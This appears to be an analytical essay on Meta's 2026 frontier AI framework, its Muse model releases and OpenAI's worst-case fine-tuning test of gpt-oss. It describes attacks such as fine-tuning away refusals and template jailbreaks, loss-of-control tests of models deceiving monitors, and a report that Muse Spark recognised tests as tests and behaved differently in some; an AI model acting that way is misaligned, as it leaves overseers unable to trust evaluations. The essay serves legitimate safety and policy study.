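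In the 2026 revision, Meta removed the procedure for reclassifying a critical model and a sentence saying that it intended "to continue to openly release models". Meta still describes sharing weights as a benefit of an open approach, but no longer states a general intention to share them.

### Stricter or looser

Meta announced the new version the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calling it "significantly updated and more rigorous" and stressing that it applies to open, API and closed models alike. Much of the framework's text supports that description. It covers more models and a wider range of attacks, and a material contribution is enough to trigger it. Meta must now validate its mitigations as well as implement them. The first version already allowed Meta to release a high-risk model once mitigations had reduced its risk to moderate, so "deploy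 with mitigations" describes the old rule more accurately than "do not release" did.

One reason to read the 2026 rule as looser is that the default has changed. In 2025, a finding of high risk put the model on hold and restricted access to a core research team, and Meta had to justify lifting the hold. Now the same finding leads Meta to look for safeguards that would permit a launch. The formal condition is almost the same, but people inside the company who want to delay a release can no longer cite a rule headed "do not release" or the unqualified statement that Meta will not release a high-risk model externally.

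The revision makes a substantive change at the critical level. Meta had promised not to develop such a model further until it found adequate mitigations. The new table allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Stelling and colleagues marked companies down for undefined phrases of this kind. The explanation below the table is stricter, requiring safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate or lower before development proceeds. A company that wanted to continue would therefore have an incentive to rely on the table.

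The new critical level is also circular where it concerns deployment. A model reaches it only if no mitigation can deal with the risk in the planned form of release, yet Meta may deploy the model once mitigations have dealt with the risk. The same problem existed in 2025. In practice, if a model is too dangerous to publish, Meta can change the plan and offer it as a service with filters and monitoring, where it may no longer be critical. That is a reasonable result for a rule about open weights, since the weights stay on Meta's servers.

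The revision makes more models subject to restrictions but weakens the requirement to withhold their weights. Which effect is larger depends on whether any mitigation that Meta accepts for a high-risk model would still work after someone retrains the model.

### Numbers for hacking

The new version contains the figures that Meta thought impossible in 2025. For the first two cybersecurity outcomes, Meta begins testing with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. A simple challenge has one target, minimal defences and a few steps. Meta gives the model no guidance and calculates pass@10, the probability that it succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts.

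If the model scores below 75 per cent in every category, Meta concludes that its risk in this area is moderate or lower. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and will not deploy it in the planned form until harder tests are complete. (One line in Meta's list of steps has this backwards and sends models below 75 per cent to the harder tests, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

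This is a fairly sensitive alarm. If each attempt at a challenge has the same chance of success, p, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

and a model reaches 75 per cent when p is only about 13 per cent. A model that fails seven times out of eight would come close to triggering the second stage.

The harder tests more closely resemble a real attack. In one, the model tries to break into a network of several machines with standard defences, gain higher privileges, move between machines and reach its objective. In another, it looks for serious vulnerabilities in a codebase of realistic size. The threshold for high risk is "reliable and consistent success", and Meta gives two examples. One is completing at least one of the difficult network challenges within ten attempts without setting off an alert. The other is working code for an agent that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. Because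 these are not fixed criteria, Meta still has room for judgment when it decides the risk level.

Meta has no equivalent score for large-scale fraud, the third cybersecurity outcome. It plans to identify what currently limits scammers and to set a threshold for each model ability that might remove those limits.

Testing for loss of control follows the same two-stage pattern. A model moves to harder tests if, for example, it can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. In the harder tests, it might do research representative of a senior Meta engineer's work, or try to deceive the systems that monitor it. Meta also gives illustrative limits on a model's tendencies: a score of at least 40 per cent on MASK, the honesty test that xAI once used, and at most 50 per cent on a test of agent misalignment. Meta's proposed safeguards against loss of control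 rely heavily on detection and monitoring, which it cannot impose on a model running on someone else's computer.

### Extra tests for open weights

A model's risk level can depend on how Meta plans to release it. For a service, Meta tests the model with tools and supporting software. If it is considering publishing the weights, or letting customers fine-tune the model through its service, it also trains the model on the dangerous subject to try to find the upper limit of its abilities. A model might therefore score 60 per cent on the simple hacking challenges before this extra training and 80 per cent after it. Meta could then offer the model as a service without further tests but would have to provisionally rate an open release as high risk.

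The test that sets a model's level now includes adversarial fine-tuning, which the first version did not mention. This is the clearest improvement for open weights. Meta does not specify how much computation or data it will use for the fine-tuning, but it promises to describe in each preparedness report the time and resources spent on testing. A weak attempt would make a model look safer than it is, and even a strong one would give only a lower bound on the worst case.

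Meta applies a similar principle to mitigations, which should withstand attacks realistic for the planned release. For a closed service, it considers attackers who try to trick the model through prompts, and for open weights it "would additionally consider adversaries capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". If Meta applies that clause strictly, most of the safeguards a company can use on its own service would not qualify for an open-weight release.

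### Refusal scores and removable refusals

In biology and chemistry, a model above the moderate level must refuse reliably before Meta will deploy it outside the company. Meta gives one numerical example, based on BioTIER, a test of how models respond to requests for information that could support biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, or at least 40 per cent when testers use a typical collection of attacks on its safeguards. Meta may raise these requirements where the model's abilities or the form of deployment increase the risk, but it does not give a separate figure for open weights.

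The numbers are low for a safeguard meant to lower a model's risk from high to moderate. A model could still pass after giving unsafe answers to a fifth of the requests without an attack and three-fifths under attack. Meta can partly make up for this with filters and monitoring on its own service.

For open weights, the result depends on which version of the model Meta tests. The published model might refuse 95 per cent of the requests, but that figure could fall to nearly zero once someone removes its refusals. If Meta tests only the published version, the criterion will be easy to meet and the result will provide almost no information about the risk. If its attacks include fine-tuning, refusal training alone will almost certainly not be enough to meet the criterion.

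The text is compatible with both approaches. Meta's passage on biology refers to "typical adversarial attacks" without mentioning retraining, and its percentages are only illustrative. But the general rule on mitigations covers all risk areas and lists continued training as an attack to consider for open weights. The stricter approach, which counts retraining as an attack, is the better reading because removing refusals is probably the most common attack on published models. On this reading, a model that is high-risk in biology cannot qualify for open release through refusals.

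An open-weight model might still qualify by giving safe answers, which the criterion accepts as well as refusals, because a model that lacks dangerous knowledge may have nothing harmful to give. Meta's April announcement listed training data filtering, safety training, and product guardrails as three layers of protection. Only filtering would offer much protection once the weights are public, and an attacker with the right data may be able to reverse it easily. A filtered model would also tend to do worse in the capability tests, so it might never reach the high level. Meta's extra training for open weights could then show how easily the model regains the missing knowledge.

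Meta could settle the question by adding a sentence to the framework stating that, for open weights, the refusal figures apply after a competent attacker with a specified budget has fine-tuned the model. Without that sentence, readers of a preparedness report have to check which version of the model Meta tested.

### The "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework"

A third name, "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", appeared in October 2026. Mint (2026) reported that a new open-weight model had passed release criteria from the framework. Meta itself used the name in its announcement of that model, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), and in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), about two models that Meta offers through its own services.

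Neither announcement gives the framework a version number, describes any changes to it, or mentions the April title. Meta may have rewritten the framework or only renamed the April text. It substantially rewrote the framework the last time it changed the name, but that is weak evidence that it did so again.

The available details suggest continuity with the April framework. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), Meta assessed Muse Wonder for cybersecurity, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control, and used the levels "high" and "moderate or lower". The April framework has the same risk areas and levels. Meta also wrote that its open-weight model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", so Meta still applies some form of threshold before publishing weights.

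The October document is therefore probably a direct successor to the April one, but its rule may differ even though the labels are the same. In April 2026, Meta kept the label "high" but changed both the criteria for that level and its consequences. The April text requires Meta to record and justify any modification in the change log, so an entry there would show whether the thresholds have changed again.

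## Meta's decisions on the Muse models

Since writing its first framework, Meta has published the weights of some models and kept others private. It released Llama 4 for download in April 2025, but a year later it offered its next major model, Muse Spark, only through its own products. It resumed publishing weights with the small Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and the very large Muse Spark Open in October. Its newest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, are closed. Meta's most detailed risk assessments cover versions of Muse Spark whose weights it did not publish.

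### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 two months after the first framework came out and does not seem to have published an assessment of the model under it. Meta did not promise to publish preparedness reports until 2026, so it may have assessed Llama 4 privately. It may also have decided that the framework did not apply. From March 2025 the framework covered only models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, and Llama "lagged behind the rest of the industry", according to an AFP story in The Straits Times, *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*.

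The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives some idea of the risk, because it compares Muse Spark with Llama 4 Maverick. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology experiments, Maverick scored 26.1 per cent and Muse Spark 49.7 per cent. On WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test from *Deep Ignorance*, the scores were much closer, at 85.9 and 88.4 per cent. Maverick was therefore probably much less useful in a laboratory than Muse Spark, though it answered factual questions almost as well. But Meta ran this comparison a year after publishing Maverick's weights, and without malicious fine-tuning.

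Llama 4 also shows why it matters which version of a model a company tests. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted that it had raised some of the model's benchmark scores by using specialised versions it never released. Those benchmarks measured performance, not safety, but a safety test on the wrong version would mislead readers in the same way.

### Muse Spark without safeguards

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, the day after it revised its framework. The Meta AI assistant runs on the model, which Fortune described as "primarily an in-house tool". The preparedness report is dated 28 April, twenty days after the launch. The delay does little harm because the model is closed and Meta can still withdraw it.

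Meta's Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang and its Director of Alignment and Risk were the main decision-makers on Muse Spark's risk level. Meta rated the model without safeguards as high-risk in chemistry and biology and moderate-risk in cybersecurity and loss of control. It gave the high rating because it could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to at least one of its threat scenarios.

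Part of the evidence came from tests of dual-use science. Muse Spark scored well above the expert baseline on practical virology, and about as well as the leading closed models. It scored 54.1 out of 100 on a test of altering DNA sequences so that they still work but escape the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Meta took these results to mean that Muse Spark and several competing models have the basic abilities needed for work with dangerous organisms. It cautioned that nobody knows what score on such a test would make a real difference to an attacker.

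Meta therefore built a second set of tests with Faculty, a consultancy, on the obstacles that usually stop an attacker. The 44 tasks cover making chemical agents, obtaining and producing biological ones, and planning and carrying out an attack. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called a model's answers "possibly enabling" if they earned at least half the points on average, and "likely enabling" if they earned at least 70 per cent. It tested three unnamed open-weight models and a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training.

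| Subject | Tasks | Muse Spark: at least possibly enabling | Strongest open-weight model: at least possibly enabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Biological threats | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 13 | 12 | 12 |

(Meta's text gives Muse Spark 53 per cent for biology, but its chart shows eight of sixteen tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of sixteen comes to 53 per cent.)

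These figures are rough. A model could earn half the points with a plan containing a mistake that would make it fail, because Meta left "critical failures" out of the results after its experts disagreed about how to define them. The strongest open-weight model also graded all the answers, including its own. But the models worked without internet access or other tools, so Meta considers the results a lower bound. A separate group of specialists reviewed some of the tasks and answers and agreed that Muse Spark could lower barriers for attackers.

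Meta rated Muse Spark high risk, giving most weight to the model's absolute performance. The open-weight model in the comparison, which anyone could already download, did about as well as Muse Spark and slightly better in biology. If Meta had judged only marginal risk against that baseline, it could have argued that Muse Spark added little and rated it moderate.

### Safeguards that depend on Meta's service

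Meta then lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" by adding safeguards. Meta AI refused 98.0 per cent of the 501 requests in the BioTIER biology test, compared with the framework's suggested minimum of 80 per cent. When testers used five standard attacks, it still refused between 92.6 and 99.2 per cent, compared with a suggested 40 per cent. It refused 99.4 per cent on Meta's own chemical weapons test.

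These results are strong for a closed service, but the five attacks were fixed templates, such as hiding a request in a poem. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over a conversation got Muse Spark to break Meta's general content rules 44.6 per cent of the time, a higher rate than for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. That test was not specific to weapons, and Meta was still planning adaptive attacks for chemistry and biology.

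The refusal figures describe the whole Meta AI service, not the model alone. Meta also relies on systems that deter persistent misuse and watch for suspicious patterns over time. It doesn't disclose how these systems work, to avoid weakening them. A downloaded model would come without this monitoring, and a user could train the refusals away.

Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of Muse Spark because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". It also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help expert groups develop new kinds of biological weapons until a future deployment made one necessary. The moderate rating therefore applies only to Meta's own products.

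The rating without safeguards better reflects the risk of an open release, because people who download a model can largely remove its safeguards. That rating may be too low, because an attacker could also train the model on dangerous material. Under the framework, Meta could have published these weights only with safeguards that withstand further training, and it described none in the report.

In July 2026 Meta began selling access to a riskier version, Muse Spark 1.1, through an API, which lets outside developers build the model into their own software. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model was still high-risk in chemistry and biology without safeguards, and Meta could no longer rule out a high rating in cybersecurity. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the model's success rate in a single attempt had risen from 65.4 to 92.9 per cent. However, it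 scored only 0.5 per cent on a test of longer, multi-stage attacks. Meta again reduced the remaining risk to moderate with safeguards designed for the API.

### Muse Glimmer

In August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters, and a compressed version runs on a good laptop or a single consumer graphics card. Meta made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark.

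Meta decided that the framework did not cover Glimmer, because the model is generally less capable than Muse Spark. It assessed Glimmer anyway "as a matter of prudence", according to the model card, which Unsloth reproduces in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, its page for a repackaged version of the model. Meta rated Glimmer "moderate or lower" in all three risk areas but tested it only in one, chemistry and biology. It inferred the other two ratings from Muse Spark, which had received the same ratings and is generally more capable.

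That inference is reasonable for cybersecurity, because Meta based Muse Spark's rating there only on what the model could do, so losing refusals and monitoring makes no difference. It is weaker for loss of control, where the rating also depended on how the model tends to behave, because distillation doesn't guarantee that a small model behaves like the large one.

In chemistry and biology, Glimmer scored 37.0 per cent on the virology test, well below Muse Spark but above the 26.1 per cent of Llama 4 Maverick. Meta compared Glimmer with two open models of similar size and with Kimi K3, a much larger Chinese model that outscored it on every test. Meta concluded that Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". This is an argument from marginal risk, which Meta did not use to lower Muse Spark's rating in April. Meta also ran its tests of attackers' obstacles and reported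 a moderate result, but gave no scores in the model card.

The card does not describe any adversarial fine-tuning, which the framework would have required if it had applied. The low scores make a dangerous result less likely, but they come from the model as Meta built it, and Meta promoted the full-precision weights as suitable for fine-tuning.

### Muse Spark Open

Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported that Meta was already planning a larger release, an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta published this model as Muse Spark Open on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. Despite its size, people can run it at home on two high-end Mac Studio computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

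Muse Spark Open differs from the Muse Spark of April in two known ways. It derives from version 1.2 instead of 1.0, and Meta gave it extra safety training for use outside the company's control, as Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reported, citing the news site SiliconANGLE. When run outside Meta's service, it also lacks the protections that the service puts around the model. The extra training would therefore have to prevent most of the misuse that refusals, detection and monitoring together prevent on Meta's service.

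It probably cannot, because fine-tuning can undo refusals and most known methods of erasing knowledge from a trained model. Muse Spark Open's size offers some protection, because retraining such a large model takes far more hardware than running it. But if one skilled group retrains it and shares the result, others only need to run it.

PyTorch, a widely used AI software project, announced support for fine-tuning the model on the day of its release in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Many legitimate customers want open weights so that they can fine-tune them. Fine-tuning is therefore an expected use of the model, and a test of only the unmodified version would miss much of the risk.

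The framework almost certainly covers Muse Spark Open, because version 1.2 succeeds two models that Meta had rated high-risk without safeguards. Meta's extra tests for open weights therefore apply, and the safeguards have to withstand retraining.

Meta says that Version 1.2 meets its framework's thresholds for release and has "strong safeguards", but neither statement includes results from adversarial fine-tuning. The model could have met the thresholds in two ways. It might have been moderate risk even without safeguards, which would be surprising after two high-risk predecessors. Or Meta might have found safeguards that still work after retraining, an important technical result that would give it good reason to publish the evidence.

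Meta could also argue that publishing Muse Spark 1.2 adds little risk because open models from other companies have caught up. By August, Kimi K3 matched or exceeded Muse Spark's April scores on most of the biology tests that Meta reported for both. But Meta had rated Muse Spark high-risk when an open model was already performing about as well. To be consistent, it would have to rate Muse Spark Open high-risk too, or explain why it now uses a different baseline.

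A preparedness report should answer these questions. The framework requires one for each frontier release, and in April Meta also promised additional reports if it released versions of Muse Spark with a different risk profile. It has already published a separate report on Muse Spark Contemplating, a version that reasons for longer. Meta does not seem to have published a report on Muse Spark Open in the first days after its release. This is not yet a breach, even though the weights are already public, because Meta promised only to publish in a timely manner and took twenty days with Muse Spark.

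Outside tests don't fill the gap, because the known ones concern the closed model:

- The security company Irregular tested hacking skills in collaboration with Meta. In Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the company found solid basic knowledge. Across this evaluation and its own, Meta reported that Muse Spark completed none of ten attacks that ran from start to finish across several machines.
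- University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes a test of how often a model chooses risky actions when it has simulated access to dangerous tools.
- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta found that this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities.

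None of these organisations could have fine-tuned the model without Meta's help, because the weights were private. Researchers can now fine-tune Muse Spark Open themselves, although no independent results seem to be available yet.

### Why Meta kept Muse Spark closed

Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk and did not publish its weights, but its preparedness report does not show that it withheld them because the model reached a risk threshold. To show that, Meta would have to say that it considered an open release and rejected it on safety grounds. In the report, Meta evaluates only a closed launch, and its account of the decision does not mention open weights.

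In October, Wang told Bloomberg that Meta usually doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. As head of AI, he helps make these decisions, so his statement is some evidence of Meta's reasons. But he made it six months after the launch of Muse Spark, and it describes a policy for Meta's best models, whatever their risk level. He also cited performance alongside security, and a company may want to keep a strong model private for purely commercial reasons.

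Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has consistently argued for wide access. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), he wrote on the day Muse Spark launched that the Muse family would include new open-source models. In a later interview, described in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he called it "quite dangerous" for companies to train more advanced models and not release them, though he acknowledged that Meta does not open everything it makes. He argued that safety comes from checks and balances, not from restricted access. If he applies that view to weights, a high risk rating would be a weak reason for him to withhold them.

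The commercial explanation fits Meta's behaviour well. *Life After Llama* described the launch of Muse Spark as a turn away from Meta's open-weights strategy, and AFP linked the change to Zuckerberg's push to compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. Three months after the launch, Meta was selling access to the model, which a company can't charge much for if its competitors can download the model and host it.

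The licence for Muse Spark Open addresses the same problem. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it may offer the model through an API. This requirement protects Meta's sales but would do little to stop someone who wants to build a weapon.

The timing also fits a commercial motive. Meta unveiled Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October and published the weights of the older Muse Spark three days later, when it had better models to sell. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September, it would not say whether it would publish that model's weights. Meta seems to publish models that are a step or more behind its best one. A cautious company might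 do the same, because it would have had longer to study an older model. But releasing a newer model does not reduce the dangerous abilities that Meta found in April.

The two explanations are compatible, since Meta may have wanted a closed product and also known that it could not justify open release under its framework. The high rating is well documented, although it comes from Meta, and the safeguards that lowered it depend on a service Meta controls. This is good evidence that the framework, applied as written, would have prevented Meta from publishing Muse Spark in April. The evidence that Meta withheld the model for this reason is weak, because Meta had strong commercial reasons to make the same choice and published a successor without first showing how the risk had fallen.

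## OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). Before the release, OpenAI trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this copy stayed below the level at which its safety framework requires strong safeguards. The framework does not explicitly commit OpenAI to withholding the weights of a model above that level, but its other rules would make such a release very hard to justify.

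### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework tracks three kinds of capability and sets two risk thresholds for each. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it could open an unprecedented route to such harm.

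| Category | High | Required at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the production of one without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack |
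| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI may deploy a model rated High only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs sufficient safeguards during development. The forum analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses at the Critical level. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it does.

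For its biology threshold, OpenAI compares the model's help with a baseline of what a novice could do given unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. Since the date is fixed, a model cannot drop below High just because a competitor has published something equally helpful. Meta's 2025 framework, by contrast, counted "existing AI models" among the resources people already have.

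OpenAI still has to judge whether a model is High. It sets scores in advance, called indicative thresholds, on a group of automated tests. Reaching one of these scores suggests that a model may be High, but the final determination also depends on how reliable the tests are and on any other evidence.

### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. It can find that a model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that OpenAI needs to do deeper research. If a model reaches the High threshold, the group also assesses whether the planned safeguards are enough.

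The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. That person can reject the group's recommendation, accept the residual risk, or decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", in the framework's words. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

For open-weight models, the board's power is useful only before release, and the framework doesn't require the board or its committee to approve a release in advance.

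### Three weeks of extra tests

OpenAI planned to publish its open model in June 2025, but chief executive Sam Altman postponed it that month for a reason unrelated to safety. He attributed the delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025).

On 11 July, Altman delayed the launch planned for the following week, writing that OpenAI needed "time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025) quotes his explanation that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, made the same point, writing that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

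OpenAI published the models twenty-five days after Altman's announcement, so it was willing to miss a public launch date to finish its tests. But Altman did not say that the model had reached a threshold, or which result would have led him to cancel the release. The delay is evidence of caution about testing, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would have withheld a model that failed.

### The questions OpenAI asked

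OpenAI first ran its automated tests on gpt-oss-120b as it planned to publish it. The model stayed below the indicative thresholds for High in all three categories. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) then describes "two additional questions":

- Could adversaries fine-tune the model "to reach High capability in the Biological and Chemical or Cyber domains"?
- Would releasing it "significantly advance the frontier of biological capabilities in open foundation models"?

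OpenAI answered no to both questions. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning results and concluded that the model did not reach High, even though OpenAI had used its own advanced training methods. On the frontier, OpenAI found that on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

Unlike the fine-tuning question, which compares the model with a threshold in the framework, the frontier question is about marginal risk and corresponds to none of the thresholds. OpenAI wrote that it investigated the frontier question because it planned to publish the weights, and that the question would matter "even without reaching High capability". The question was therefore an additional test, since OpenAI would have had a reason to hold back a model that stayed below High but went well beyond every other open model.

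OpenAI did not say what it would have done if either answer had been yes. The framework partly answers this for a High model, but nothing required OpenAI to withhold a model that advanced the frontier without reaching High. OpenAI's researchers say their findings "contributed to" the decision to release, so there may have been other reasons.

### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, describe the fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers had previously reported mostly how often their open models refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues argue that measuring refusals tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter.

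OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The attacker's main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. OpenAI did this training with the same system it used for its own reasoning models.

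In their attack, Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a test of graduate-level science. The researchers then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

The team trained the model to answer biology questions while using a web browser. The training data combined public datasets, material from specialists, and laboratory procedures into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors. The team added the faulty procedures because early experiments showed that the model fell furthest short of human experts at finding such errors. For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in a simulated computer environment.

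The team did not fine-tune the model for AI self-improvement. It judged that gpt-oss was far from High in this category, and expected little gain from more training because the model had already been trained on many software and research tasks. It also left out the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on the reasonable ground that the larger model was more capable.

### Results in biology

OpenAI compared the models with human experts on several tests, most of them about harmless laboratory work that resembles a step in making a weapon.

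| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Give accurate information on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored higher |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions that normally require hands-on experience or contacts in the field | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' consensus | Every model scored between the two |
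| ProtocolQA | Find and fix errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert; 54% for the higher baseline | Every model scored below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for procedures that are not online | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Every model scored lower |

Fine-tuned gpt-oss was therefore good at explaining biology but weak at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI relied on this weakness when it concluded that the model was below High. The distinction is reasonable because a novice who follows correct instructions will still run into problems at the bench, but it makes the conclusion depend on a narrow set of skills.

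Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as their main closed comparison. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a weaker model should be below it too. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and scored lower on their other three internal tests. (They tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, so their figures differ slightly from those in the model card.)

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the most dangerous versions of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model available when SecureBio began. SecureBio also tried the model on design tasks and probed it by hand. In its summary of the results in the model card, OpenAI ranks gpt-oss above DeepSeek's model and below o3 in reliability and depth.

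The fine-tuned model's scores were closer to those of other open models. Wallace and colleagues found it comparable to Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA. On the long-form questions, it was statistically indistinguishable from all three open models they tested. But on TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was significantly better than the others even before the extra training.

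### Results in hacking

Fine-tuning helped less in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test. The fine-tuned model improved slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance, and OpenAI reports that the model scored three percentage points below o3.

OpenAI also gave the models five simulated networks in which they had to plan and complete an attack. One required the model to move between several machines and break into an online shop. No model completed any of the five without hints. (The two documents disagree on whether hints were enough: the model card reports no successes even with hints, while Wallace and colleagues suggest that there were some.)

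Removing refusals did not change these scores because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. Web access hardly helped either. The model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools, or giving up too early on a promising approach. More training on hacking does little to fix these general weaknesses.

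An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how much this would help by fitting the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

to their results. This is the formula behind Meta's pass@10, with k attempts instead of ten and an added exponent, α. Meta's version treats the attempts as independent. A value of α below 1 makes each repetition less useful, because a model that misunderstood a problem once will probably do so again.

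On this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. Making that many attempts is feasible for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer, but probably not for someone attacking a live network, where hundreds of failures would attract attention.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and could question OpenAI's researchers for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

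Some of the changes were substantial and made the attack stronger or the measurements more trustworthy. OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, updated an old virology test, and added a troubleshooting test whose answers the model could not have seen in training.

OpenAI rejected three of the urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and keep the best one. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little gain from repeating everything.
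- They proposed substituting the open model's answers wherever a closed model refused, to see how far the two together could help an attacker. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused the harmless questions used in most of the tests.
- They suggested removing ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap.

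The disagreement over ProtocolQA matters to the result because OpenAI describes the test as a required part of its assessment, and gpt-oss did badly on it. If a model must do well on ProtocolQA to count as High, keeping the test makes a High rating less likely. The new troubleshooting test also supported a rating below High, so it is less likely that ProtocolQA's flaws alone kept gpt-oss below that level.

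The reviewers advised on the method but had no vote on the release. OpenAI published a list of their recommendations and its replies, so readers can judge some of the disagreements themselves.

### How strong is the evidence?

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may not have drawn out everything the model can do. The training data was small and incomplete. It contained no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, for instance. Their tools were fairly simple, and they did not try to put back the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out before training. (They did find that halving some of the biology data had made little difference to the model's scores.)

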